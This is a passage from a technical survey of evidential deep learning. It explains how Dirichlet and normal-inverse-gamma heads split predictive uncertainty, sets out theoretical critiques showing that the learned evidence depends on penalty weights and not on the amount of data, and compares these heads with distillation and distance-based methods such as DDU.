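Labels constrain the mean of the Dirichlet but do not directly constrain S, the amount of evidence. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, point out that the usual classification loss depends only on the mean, so the parameters (2, 2) and (200, 200) give the same loss. Training schemes therefore need something else to determine S, and they differ mainly in what they use.

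Sensoy and colleagues use the expected squared distance between the label and a list of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet. With yₖ equal to 1 for the observed class and 0 for the others, this is

Σ [(yₖ − mₖ)² + mₖ(1 − mₖ) / (S + 1)]

The first term measures the error of the mean, and the second is the Dirichlet variance, which shrinks as evidence grows. For a fair coin, the expected loss is 0.667 with Beta(1,1) and 0.505 with Beta(50,50). More evidence lowers the loss even if the data contain only a few tosses.

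The training loss includes a penalty that reduces evidence on examples the network cannot classify correctly. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the predicted Dirichlet to a flat one, computed after resetting the observed class's parameter to 1 so that only evidence for the wrong classes counts. The penalty's weight rises to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, which stops the outputs from becoming flat too early.

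The penalty makes vacuity depend on noise. If an input always has the same label, the network can avoid the penalty by giving no evidence to the other classes, and more evidence for the right class keeps lowering the loss. But for a fair coin, evidence for either side is penalized on half the tosses. With the penalty at full weight, the expected loss is lowest at about 0.12 units of evidence for each side, which gives a vacuity of 0.89 whether the training data contains ten tosses or ten thousand. A coin toss with plenty of training data can therefore have almost the same vacuity as an input for which the network gives no evidence.

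Sensoy and colleagues illustrated the benefits of an evidential network by rotating an image of the digit 1. As the rotation increased, an ordinary network confidently classified the image as a 2 and then a 5, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. That rise is a useful warning of error, but it does not show that the network's evidence corresponds to an actual number of observations.

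Joo, Chung and Seo (2020), in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability*, derive the loss from Bayes' rule instead. Their method, belief matching, starts from a Dirichlet prior and treats the label as an observation that updates it. The network learns to match the result by minimising

−E[log p_y] + λ × (divergence from the predicted Dirichlet to the flat one)

where p_y is the probability of the observed class and λ sets the strength of the prior. If the true class probabilities at an input are qₖ, the minimum is at αₖ = 1 + qₖ/λ. The mean is then close to the true probabilities when λ is small, which is what one would want. But the total evidence is 1/λ at every training input. With λ = 0.01 it is 100, both for an input with one label and for an input with a thousand, because the loss applies the penalty again for each label. Theoretical work has since shown that the problem is not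 specific to this loss.

The scale of the parameters is also a choice. Joo and colleagues show that multiplying the trained parameters by λ is equivalent to using a weaker prior, with λ in place of 1 for each class. With λ = 0.01 and two classes, an input that always has the same label gets the parameters (101, 1) before rescaling and (1.01, 0.01) after it. Both have a mean of 0.99, but the epistemic share of the variance, 1/(S + 1) where S is the sum of the parameters, rises from about 1% to about 50%. Users who report an epistemic percentage from such a head need to say which prior they chose.

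### Training with examples of unfamiliar inputs

Prior networks (Malinin and Gales, 2018) learn their evidence from explicit targets, which are a sharp Dirichlet centred near the correct class for ordinary training examples and a flat Dirichlet for out-of-distribution examples. Malinin and Gales call the spread of the output Dirichlet distributional uncertainty and keep it separate from uncertainty about the weights. If this spread is used alone as the epistemic part, it measures whether an input resembles the examples with sharp targets or those with flat ones.

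The original loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the prediction. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) identified a problem with this loss when labels are noisy. Suppose two classes are equally likely at an input, and the target Dirichlet has parameters (101, 1) or (1, 101), depending on the label. Averaged over labels, the loss is lowest for a distribution over the first class's probability with one peak near 0 and another near 1. The closest single Dirichlet has parameters of about (0.21, 0.21), with most of its density near 0 and 1. Its epistemic variance is 0.18, more than twice the 0.083 of the flat target used for unfamiliar inputs.

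Reversing the order of the two distributions in the divergence solves this. The loss is then lowest when the predicted distribution's parameters are the average of the target parameters, (51, 51). This distribution has a single sharp peak at 0.5 and an epistemic variance of 0.0024. The change also reduced the error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 14.7% to 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network and 6.6% for an ensemble of five.

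The same problem may explain a result in the 2018 paper. Malinin and Gales added strong noise to handwritten digits and tested whether uncertainty measures could separate them from characters in other alphabets. They evaluated each measure by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. Mutual information scored 0.223, much worse than chance. Differential entropy, which measures how evenly the Dirichlet spreads its density, scored 0.998. A Dirichlet with its density at the ends has high mutual information but low differential entropy, so we would expect these results if noisy digits produced such distributions.

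Even with the divergence reversed, the developer must still choose how sharp to make the in-distribution targets, which unfamiliar examples to train on, and how much weight to give them. The sharpness is typically set to 100 units of evidence, regardless of how many similar examples the network has seen. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, object that no finite set can represent everything outside the training distribution, and that the network can still assign high evidence to a new kind of input. These objections apply most strongly when the unfamiliar test inputs resemble those used in training, because success then shows only that the network has learned to recognise that kind of input.

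### Deriving evidence from a density

Posterior networks limit the total evidence instead. An encoder network first maps an input to a short list of features z. For each class c, a density model then estimates how common such features are among the training examples of that class. If there are N_c of these examples, the evidence for the class is

e_c = N_c × density of z in class c

and, as before, adding 1 gives the Dirichlet parameter. A density must integrate to 1, so the evidence for a class integrates to N_c over the feature space. Giving more evidence to features near the training data leaves less for features elsewhere. This lets the network respond to unfamiliar inputs without having seen any during training.

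For example, a class with 5,000 training images gets 50 units of evidence where the density is 0.01 and 0.005 units where the density is 0.000001. An image of a digit halfway between a 0 and a 6 can have substantial evidence for both classes, so its aleatoric uncertainty is high but its epistemic uncertainty is low. An image of a shoe should have almost no evidence for any class.

Charpentier and colleagues use a normalising flow as the density model, which turns a simple distribution into a flexible one through a series of invertible transformations. They train it together with the encoder, using a loss equal to the expected log loss minus the Dirichlet's entropy weighted by 0.00001. Apart from a constant, this is belief matching with λ equal to that weight. Without the density, the loss would push the evidence to 100,000 units everywhere in the training data, so in practice the density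 is the main limit on the evidence.

However, the formula gives examples per unit volume of feature space, not a count of examples. If an encoder halves all distances in a six-dimensional feature space, every density, and therefore the evidence, rises by a factor of 2⁶ = 64, although the data have not changed. In addition, the evidence is lower for unfamiliar inputs only if the encoder gives them unfamiliar features. If it maps the shoe to the same place as a 6, the density model assigns both the same density.

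*Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to numerical outcomes and counts. It uses one density for the evidence and a separate output for the predicted distribution. Increasing the evidence budget with the number of features helps in practice. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions on the encoder and the density, evidence approaches zero as an input moves infinitely far from the origin in almost any direction. This improves on ordinary networks, which can become more confident far from the data. The result has little bearing on photographs, though, because pixel values have a fixed range and unfamiliar images can't be arbitrarily far away.

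### Deep evidential regression

For numerical outcomes, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, assume that each outcome has Gaussian noise with an unknown mean μ and variance σ². The head has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which are the parameters of a normal-inverse-gamma distribution over μ and σ². In this distribution σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β, and μ is Gaussian with mean γ and variance σ²/ν. From these outputs:

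- Prediction: γ
- Aleatoric variance: β / (α − 1)
- Epistemic variance: β / (ν(α − 1))

Amini and colleagues interpret ν as the number of imaginary observations used to estimate the mean. The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, so when ν is 4, the epistemic variance is always a quarter of the aleatoric variance.

The main loss is minus the logarithm of the density that the head gives to the observed outcome after averaging over all possible means and variances. This average is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its centre is γ, its degrees of freedom are 2α, and its squared scale is

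β(1 + ν) / (να)

The difficulty is that β and ν appear only in this combination. With α = 3, these two heads predict exactly the same Student-t distribution, and therefore have the same main loss on any data:

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |

The data can determine only the total variance, so the split between noise and epistemic uncertainty comes from a penalty, λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), which reduces evidence where the prediction is wrong. Noise makes |y − γ| positive even when γ is exactly the true mean, so the penalty always favours a smaller ν. If training could reduce the combined loss without limit, ν would approach zero and all the variance would count as epistemic, including pure noise. In practice, training stops earlier, so the split depends on λ, the starting weights and the length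 of training. Amini and colleagues report overconfidence with λ = 0 and inflated uncertainty when λ is too high. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) reruns their synthetic experiment with different formulas for both parts.

In that experiment, Amini and colleagues trained the network on a noisy cubic curve between −4 and 4, and its epistemic variance grew outside this range as intended. On nine small benchmark datasets, its negative log-likelihood matched or beat those of dropout and an ensemble. That score depends only on the Student-t distribution, so it supports the network's estimate of total uncertainty but can't test how the network divides that total between noise and model uncertainty.

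### What each scheme assumes

The table shows what the developer has to supply in each case.

| Scheme | Prior | Distribution family | Settings that affect the evidence | OOD training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error with a penalty | 1 per class | Dirichlet, parameters of at least 1 | Penalty weight and its schedule | Not needed |
| Prior networks | Flat target for unfamiliar inputs | Dirichlet, any positive parameters | Sharpness of targets, weight of OOD loss | Needed |
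| Belief matching | 1 per class, or λ after rescaling | Dirichlet | λ | Not needed |
| Posterior networks | 1 per class | Dirichlet, with a density over features | Evidence budget, feature space, entropy weight | Not needed |
| Deep evidential regression | No usable zero-evidence prior, so a penalty replaces it | Gaussian noise, normal-inverse-gamma | λ | Not needed |

The prior matters more as the number of classes grows. With a prior weight of 1 per class, a mean probability of 0.9 for one of ten classes takes 80 units of evidence if the others have none. With a thousand classes, it takes 8,990. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant that makes the total prior weight adjustable, and reports that this improves the uncertainty estimates. The survey also notes that when the function that turns scores into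 evidence sets negative scores to zero, the network learns nothing from examples with no evidence, so most recent work uses smoother or exponential functions.

The distribution family limits what a head can represent. If Dirichlet parameters can't fall below 1, the epistemic variance of a yes-or-no prediction can't exceed 0.083. Such a head can't reproduce the even split between 0.9 and 0.1 in the first worked example, which has a variance of 0.16, but an ensemble whose members disagree strongly can.

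### One forward pass and current use

Evidential heads are attractive mainly because they need little compute. An ensemble of five needs five trained networks and five passes per prediction, while an evidential head needs one network and one pass. In Amini and colleagues' benchmarks, an evidential prediction took about 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 4 for five-member ensembles and five-sample dropout, even though both of those ran in parallel. This speed matters for a robot or a car that has to react to every camera frame.

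Ulmer and colleagues compared a single prior network with an ensemble and with dropout on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. At a point far from all three species, the prior network's Dirichlet was almost flat, while 50 ensemble members and 50 dropout samples still mostly favoured two of the species. They also note that a network with one set of weights cannot show how much its prediction would vary under other plausible weights.

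Training the head to imitate an ensemble can recover some of that information, because the second-order targets then come from real disagreement between models. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) does this for numerical outcomes and reports that the single network keeps the ensemble's accuracy and uncertainty estimates, whereas prior networks trained on labels alone usually predict less accurately than an ensemble. Training takes more compute, but prediction still requires running only one network. The head also learns any errors that the ensemble's members share.

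Chemists were among the early users of evidential regression. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) describes it alongside dropout and variance heads, and cites Soleimany and colleagues, who applied it to molecular properties. Researchers are also still extending the classification heads. Gillis and Trappenberg list a 2025 version by Yoon and Kim that replaces the Dirichlet with a more flexible family. *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) adds a new evidence vector to the Dirichlet parameters at each step of a decision, so the distribution gets steadily sharper. Bayes' rule would justify this if each step supplied independent observations, but if two steps extract the same information from an input, the sum counts it twice.

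General guides give these heads a smaller role. Haußmann and colleagues include them only for completeness and cover ensembles, Bayesian networks and other methods more fully. Recent results on large image datasets help explain why. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet using the same 50-layer network design. When the networks could decline to answer their most uncertain cases, both evidential deep learning and posterior networks did worse than a single ordinary network. They were also among the worst methods at detecting images very different from the training data. The early papers had reported some of their best results on this task, using digits and small photographs.

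## Why a training loss does not teach a network how much it knows

An evidential head learns its mean probabilities from the labels, but the amount of evidence it outputs depends on a penalty, target or density that the developer supplies. Several theoretical papers since 2022 argue that a better loss can't fix this, even though proper scoring rules work well for first-order predictions. A label provides evidence about the outcome probabilities, but not about how reliable the network's estimates of them are.

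### Labels are not samples of probabilities

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation*, begin with the example of a coin. Many tosses give a good estimate of its probability of heads. A second-order distribution describes a belief about that probability, so there is no true version to compare it with. Estimating it from data would require a sample of different probabilities drawn from it, which cannot exist because the coin has only one probability of heads.

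Many evidential losses avoid this problem by averaging an ordinary loss over the possible probabilities. With squared loss, as in the method of Sensoy and colleagues, this adds the variance of the second-order distribution Q to the squared error of its mean, so any spread raises the loss. If a coin lands heads twice in three tosses, the average loss is lowest when Q has mean 2/3 and variance 0, which means complete certainty that the probability of heads is exactly 2/3. The same Q minimizes the loss after 3,000 tosses with 2,000 heads. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), as squared and logarithmic loss both are. A Dirichlet never quite reaches the minimum, because assigning it more evidence always lowers the loss a little further.

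Bengs and colleagues note that the same thing happens to first-order predictions. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain and picks "rain" or "dry" at random with those odds. The forecast is right 58% of the time, but always saying "rain" would be right 70% of the time. Scoring random draws from a belief favours making the same prediction every time, whatever the belief is.

### One penalty per label

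The usual remedy is a penalty that keeps Q close to a flat prior Q₀, and it looks Bayesian. For N tosses of a coin, the Bayesian posterior is the Q that minimises

Σ E[−log p_y] + KL(Q, Q₀)

where the sum runs over the tosses, p_y is the probability of the side that came up, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Evidential training includes the divergence, with a weight λ, in the loss for every example. Over N tosses the total is

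Σ E[−log p_y] + Nλ KL(Q, Q₀)

Under Bayes' rule, the labels eventually outweigh the prior because there are N labels and only one prior. In evidential training, the prior's weight grows as fast as the number of labels. The two expressions agree only if λ = 1/N. Bengs and colleagues consider reducing λ as the dataset grows, but object that this would control the network's uncertainty from outside. The same λ also applies to every input, even though some inputs resemble thousands of training examples and others only a few.

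They set two conditions for a good second-order loss. The first is that average uncertainty should never rise as data accumulate and should fall at some stage. The second is that Q should shrink to a point at the true probabilities with unlimited data. They prove that an averaged convex loss without a penalty fails because the best Q is a point for every sample size. With a penalty, they argue that Q never shrinks to a point if the penalty weight λ is too large and is always a point if λ is too small.

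Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in the proofs of both claims about λ. The proofs take the entropy of a point to be 0, which is correct for a list of outcomes but not for a continuous quantity. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy log w, which is 0 at width 1 and −4.6 at width 0.01, and falls without limit as the interval narrows. A point therefore has an infinite penalty and cannot be the best Q for any positive λ. The claim about small λ is false, but the claim about large λ holds for every positive λ.

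In the 2022 paper's simulation, Bengs and colleagues computed the best Q for a fair coin under squared loss and measured Q's entropy over 1,000 bins, where a flat distribution scores 9.97. With λ = 0.1, the entropy fell from 7.4 after 10 tosses to 1.6 after 100,000, so uncertainty shrank with more data. It would not shrink with one penalty per label. The entropy was 6.53 both for 100 tosses with λ = 0.1 and for 10,000 tosses with λ = 10. This matches a bell curve with variance λ/(2N), the solution when the penalty counts once for the whole dataset. The simulation shows how strongly the answer depends on λ, but it understates the problem with the losses that networks actually use.

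### The search for a proper second-order scoring rule

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), the same three researchers, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, asked whether any other loss could work. They extended the idea of a proper scoring rule to second-order predictions. A loss is proper if reporting a forecaster's real belief Q gives the lowest expected loss under Q, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher one. They concluded that there seems to be no strictly proper loss for second-order predictions.

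A short calculation shows why. The loss depends on the report R and the observed label y. Someone who believes Q expects label y with probability m_y, the mean of p_y under Q, so the expected loss of the report is

Σ m_y L(R, y)

The expected loss of a report depends on the belief only through its mean. In the first worked example, network A's belief put all its weight on a probability of 0.5, and network B's was split equally between 0.9 and 0.1. Both beliefs have a mean of 0.5, so every report has the same expected loss under both, and no loss can make the honest report the only best choice in both cases.

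The 2023 paper claims a stronger result for both classes and numerical outcomes. Its theorems state that under certain conditions, which the paper acknowledges are not exhaustive, no loss can be even proper, let alone strictly proper. This claim is too strong, because one set of conditions for classes covers losses that are lower whenever Q gives the observed class a higher mean probability. For two classes, the Brier score of Q's mean is such a loss, and it is proper. But it ignores the spread of Q, so it does not help with epistemic uncertainty.

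Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning a second-order distribution requires a prior, which then affects how uncertain the result is. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) relates this conclusion to evaluation, arguing that a loss on observed outcomes cannot account for a method's epistemic uncertainty.

### Comparison with retrained networks

Without a true second-order distribution, researchers need another standard for judging whether a network's epistemic uncertainty is the right size. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose training many ordinary networks, each on a fresh training set of the same size from the same source. The networks' predictions for an input form a reference distribution, and an evidential network of similar design should output a distribution close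 to it.

The reference depends on the architecture, loss and optimiser, so Jürgens and colleagues do not call it a ground truth. It also does not include the shared errors that Jiménez and colleagues count as bias. But it is a reasonable minimum standard and, unlike a belief, can be measured in a simulation.

Jürgens and colleagues find that the problem with a loss depends on where it averages over Q:

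- If the loss scores the average prediction, as in deep evidential regression, many second-order distributions can fit the data equally well, so the data can't determine the spread. For counts, with a Gamma distribution over the average rate, the parameters are unique. But they are whichever ones best fit the scatter of the counts, with no guarantee of matching the reference.
- If the loss averages the scores of the individual predictions, as in posterior networks, a point is one of the best solutions for any sufficiently flexible network. This extends the coin result to networks with inputs and to numerical outcomes and counts.

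A penalty prevents the collapse to a point and helps to choose between equally good fits, but its weight λ sets the total epistemic uncertainty across the training inputs. This is because minimising a loss plus λ times a penalty gives the same answer as minimising the loss while holding the total penalty to a level that λ determines. The loss then determines how the network divides that uncertainty among the inputs. The theorem is fairly weak, since it shows only that for any data source there is some λ and some input for which the prediction differs from the reference. It does not rule out that a well-chosen λ could come close.

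Their simulation tests this on a simple problem. The training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of a "yes" rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back. For training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, they built the reference by training a small network on each of 100 resampled sets. They then compared it with evidential networks on inputs from 0 to 1, so half the range had no training data.

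When the loss averaged individual scores without a penalty, the 95% intervals had almost no width. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data. This happened at all three sample sizes. When the loss scored the average prediction, two runs on the same data could give very different intervals. Jürgens and colleagues also tried six values of λ from 0 to 0.5, and none brought the predictions close to the reference in either half of the range.

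In a second experiment, they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples for up to 15,000 passes. With averaged scores and no penalty, the parameters of the predicted distribution were still growing at the end, so the amount of evidence depended on when training stopped. These experiments used a toy problem with one input variable, but an evidential head that can't match the reference on this problem is unlikely to match it on photographs, where nobody can check whether it does.

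### An optimum that does not depend on the amount of data

Shen and colleagues calculate exactly what the penalised loss leads to. Let ηₖ be the true probability of class k at an input, and let the prior be a Dirichlet with parameters α₀. Averaged over the possible labels, the loss is

−E[Σ ηₖ log pₖ] + λ KL(Q, Dir(α₀))

Writing out the divergence and taking λ outside gives

λ E[log Q(p) − log Dir(p; α₀) − Σ (ηₖ/λ) log pₖ]

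A Dirichlet density is a product of powers of the probabilities. Multiplying it by each pₖ raised to the power ηₖ/λ therefore gives another Dirichlet, with ηₖ/λ added to each parameter. The loss is then, apart from a constant,

λ KL(Q, Dir(α₀ + η/λ))

This is lowest when Q equals Dir(α₀ + η/λ). The number of training examples does not appear anywhere.

Shen and colleagues show that this optimum, given earlier for belief matching, applies much more widely. Belief matching, posterior networks and prior networks with the reversed divergence have different motivations, but all minimise the same objective on ordinary training data. The squared-error loss with a penalty towards a flat Dirichlet also has a fixed target, though that target has no simple formula.

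For a fair coin and a flat prior, the optimum can be compared with what Bayes' rule gives after equal numbers of heads and tails:

| | Distribution | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential loss, λ = 0.1, any number of tosses | Beta(6,6) | 0.0192 |
| Evidential loss, λ = 0.01, any number of tosses | Beta(51,51) | 0.0024 |
| Bayes' rule, 10 tosses | Beta(6,6) | 0.0192 |
| Bayes' rule, 100 tosses | Beta(51,51) | 0.0024 |
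| Bayes' rule, 10,000 tosses | Beta(5001,5001) | 0.000025 |

Each value of λ is right for only one number of tosses. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the epistemic variance about eightfold with no change in the data. It also raises the noise estimate, the average entropy, from 0.653 to 0.688 nats, although the coin's true entropy stays at 0.693 nats.

The same reasoning applies to any loss that averages a fixed function of the prediction and the label over the examples. The prediction that minimizes such a loss at a given input depends only on the label frequencies there and on the settings, so the amount of data can affect the network's prediction only by changing how close training gets to that minimum.

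The penalty weight in evidential deep learning varies a lot in current practice. In their 2026 comparison, Hofman and colleagues used a final weight of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet. They use vacuity as the epistemic score, and because the penalties differ so much, a vacuity of 0.2 need not mean the same thing for the two networks.

Shen and colleagues checked the theory by training evidential networks on CIFAR images with increasing amounts of data. Test accuracy rose, but the average mutual information on test images stayed almost constant and never approached zero. The aleatoric estimate changed with λ, as the formula predicts.

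### Evidence as a measure of familiarity

If the evidence does not reflect the amount of data, something else must explain why evidential networks do well at OOD detection. Shen and colleagues compare these networks to energy-based detectors, which add up the exponentiated class scores of an ordinary classifier and treat a high total as a sign that the input is familiar. Training raises the total on familiar examples and lowers it on unfamiliar ones.

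An evidential head does much the same. With ten classes, a flat prior and λ = 0.01, the Dirichlet parameters should add up to 110 on training inputs, compared with 10 for a flat Dirichlet. But unless training includes OOD examples, the loss does not constrain the total on unfamiliar inputs, so whether it falls there depends on how the network extrapolates.

To test this reading, Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with λ between 0.1 and 0.0001 and measured how well they detected images from four other sources, including house numbers and corrupted photographs. Smaller values of λ generally gave a higher AUROC. With λ = 0.0001, a network that minimizes the loss assigns every training image the evidence of 10,000 observations. This plainly misstates what the network knows, but it works well for distinguishing training images from unfamiliar ones.

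The more complex methods showed no clear advantage over belief matching on real images. Shen and colleagues found that prior networks, which train on out-of-distribution examples, were sensitive to the choice of architecture. The density models in posterior networks could perform poorly even with a moderate number of features.

Jürgens and colleagues accept that OOD detection needs only the right ranking of inputs, and think this probably explains the strong results. They suggest that the scores may approximate the density of the training data in feature space, but say this needs more research. If the goal is only to flag strange images, the ranking argument is a good answer to the criticism that the amount of evidence is arbitrary.

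At the optimum, epistemic variance differs between training inputs only because their noise differs, so it is a poor guide for active learning. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.0024 for a fair coin and 0.0009 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A learner that ranks inputs by this variance will request more labels for the fair coin even after a million tosses.

Some papers use evidential learning despite these limits. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) estimates document relevance from users' clicks. It acknowledges that the optimum of an evidential loss is a single point, and treats evidential learning as a heuristic, with an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the predictions from collapsing to that point. This preserves some spread, but the amount depends on the penalty weight and the stopping time.

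### New penalties, possibility functions and imprecise labels

Some recent changes to evidential learning solve a different problem. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, report that an evidential network with the original squared-error loss reached about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, nearly 40 percentage points below an ordinary classifier. They attribute the failure to examples with almost no evidence, where gradients shrink towards zero even with the smoother activation functions that most recent work uses. To fix this, they propose a new family of activation functions and a term that encourages evidence for the correct class. They call this work "orthogonal" to the debate about what the uncertainty means, and it does not answer the objections of Bengs and Shen.

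Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, respond to the complaint that evidential losses have no sound derivation. They replace the second-order distribution with a possibility function, which gives each candidate prediction a score between 0 and 1. The best candidate scores 1, and the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a score of 1 for every candidate represents complete ignorance. They score each setting of the weights by how well it fits the training data. A prediction for an input gets the score of the best-fitting weights that produce it, and a network learns to approximate these scores with a function shaped like a Dirichlet.

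This gives the target a clear meaning without an integral over the weights. To compute it, Ni and colleagues assume a network so flexible that it can change its prediction at one input without fitting the others worse. The score of a prediction at a training input is then the probability it gives to that input's own label. The training loss averages over labels instead of combining them, and it adds a penalty, again scaled by λ, on evidence for the wrong classes.

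For many tosses of a fair coin and parameters (a, a), the average loss without the penalty is roughly 0.693 + 1/(4a). This falls as a grows, so the optimum again depends on λ and not on the number of tosses. Ni and colleagues report that their epistemic uncertainty falls as the CIFAR-100 training set grows, while that of the original evidential method rises at some points. This is a real improvement, but it must come from how the network learns and generalises, because the optimum of the loss for repeated labels does not produce it.

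The theory behind possibility functions is still developing. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) presents a general method for approximating them and describes the link between evidential losses and formal epistemic uncertainty as an open research topic.

Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, replace each training example's label with a set of plausible label distributions, such as all those that give "cat" at least 70%. One output head minimises the worst-case loss over the set and another minimises the best-case loss, and the distance between their predictions is the epistemic score. This score reflects ambiguity in the annotations, and Wang and Chau say that it complements the uncertainty from limited data. An example with a single definite label gives both heads the same target, even if there are few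 similar examples.

### Learning the distribution from an ensemble

Distillation, which trains one network to imitate others, answers the original objection most directly. Several trained networks give a sample of predicted probabilities for each input, whereas no sample of true probabilities exists for a coin. Shen and colleagues point out that the 2023 impossibility result does not apply, because the loss now compares the prediction with a target distribution instead of a label.

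They propose a version based on the bootstrap:

1. Draw several random subsets of the training data and train an ordinary classifier on each.
2. Record the class probabilities that every classifier gives for each training input.
3. Train a single network to output the Dirichlet that gives these recorded probabilities the highest likelihood.

More data should make the classifiers' predictions agree more closely, which narrows the Dirichlet. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, the epistemic estimate fell as the training set grew. The method was also among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and misclassified ones, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-100. An older method that distils an ordinary ensemble also did well. Shen and colleagues have not yet proved that the epistemic estimate vanishes with unlimited data. The bootstrap also underestimated the full variance in retraining experiments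 by Jiménez and colleagues, and a distilled network can't recover variation missing from its teachers.

A poorly chosen penalty can also make a distilled model a worse copy of its teacher. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains a language model to output a Dirichlet, and notes that a penalty towards a flat Dirichlet limits the evidence but also pushes the class probabilities towards equality. Penalising only the total evidence avoids this, but can leave every input with the same amount, so that the model expresses only aleatoric uncertainty. The paper instead pulls the evidence for each input towards an average learned for the whole dataset. The evidence can then still differ between inputs, but those differences have to come from the teacher.

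Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, skip the evidential loss altogether. They run an ensemble on each input and choose the Dirichlet whose mean and variance match the members' predictions. For two classes, with mean m and variance v, the parameters must add up to

m(1 − m)/v − 1

If the members average 0.5 with a variance of 0.01, the sum is 24 and the result is Beta(12,12). The evidence depends on how much the members disagree, and there is no λ to choose. Unlike distillation, the method has to run every member for each prediction.

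Evidential training can be fragile. In one example, two evidential networks differed only in how gradually training introduced the penalty. One learned normally, while the other's accuracy fell to chance as its evidence grew without limit. The failed network still had a low expected calibration error, a common measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, because its confidence was as low as its accuracy.

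## Using distance from the training data as the epistemic part

Evidential heads can detect unfamiliar inputs even though their evidence is not a count of observations. Distance methods measure familiarity directly, by how far an input is from the training data. Because a network has learned little about inputs unlike its training data, these methods can use that distance to estimate epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the ordinary class probabilities for the aleatoric part.

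The distance between two images' raw pixels is a poor measure of how similar they are, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values but not what it shows. Most methods therefore compare features, the numbers that a network computes just before its output layer.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, propose a deliberately simple version, DDU for short:

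1. Train an ordinary classifier that has residual connections and spectral normalisation, both explained below.
2. Pass the training set through it once and record each example's feature vector z.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of the vectors in each class, which fits one Gaussian per class.
4. For a new input, add up the densities of these Gaussians at z, weighted by how common each class is.
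5. If the total density is high, read the entropy of the class probabilities as aleatoric uncertainty. If it is low, trust neither the entropy nor the prediction.

The user has to choose the cut-off, for example the density that 95% of held-out familiar inputs exceed.

The entropy decomposition shows why a single network's entropy is unreliable at low density. Suppose an ensemble has the same total uncertainty on two inputs but more mutual information on the first. Its members' average entropy must then be lower on the first, so at least one member has lower entropy on the input with more epistemic uncertainty. A single network might be that member. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and showed them pictures of clothing, the entropy ranged from low to high.

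The Gaussians could also supply class probabilities, but they fit the features, not the labels. In a toy dataset with 4% wrong labels, they gave an ambiguous point no aleatoric uncertainty. An earlier method, DUQ, used the distance to the nearest class centre for both kinds of uncertainty. An ambiguous digit lies between two centres, so DUQ can give it a score similar to that of an input that is not a digit.

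### The Mahalanobis distance

The density of a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ falls with the Mahalanobis distance d from its mean:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is a distance in standard deviations that allows for correlation between features. Suppose a class has two features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Then

d² = (z₁² − 1.8z₁z₂ + z₂²) / 0.19

An input with features (2, 2) has d² = 4.2, so it is about 2.1 standard deviations from the mean. An input with features (1, −1) is half as far from the mean in a straight line, but it has d² = 20, or 4.5 standard deviations, because the two features almost always move together in training. Its density is nearly 2,700 times lower than the first input's. Some detectors report the smallest Mahalanobis distance to any class mean instead of the density, usually with one covariance matrix for all classes.

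In the 2021 experiments, DDU often matched an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images while running only one network. The figures below are AUROCs. The ensembles had five networks on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. ImageNet-O contains images of classes that ImageNet lacks.

| Training images, unfamiliar images, network | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers, Wide-ResNet | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.972 |
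| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
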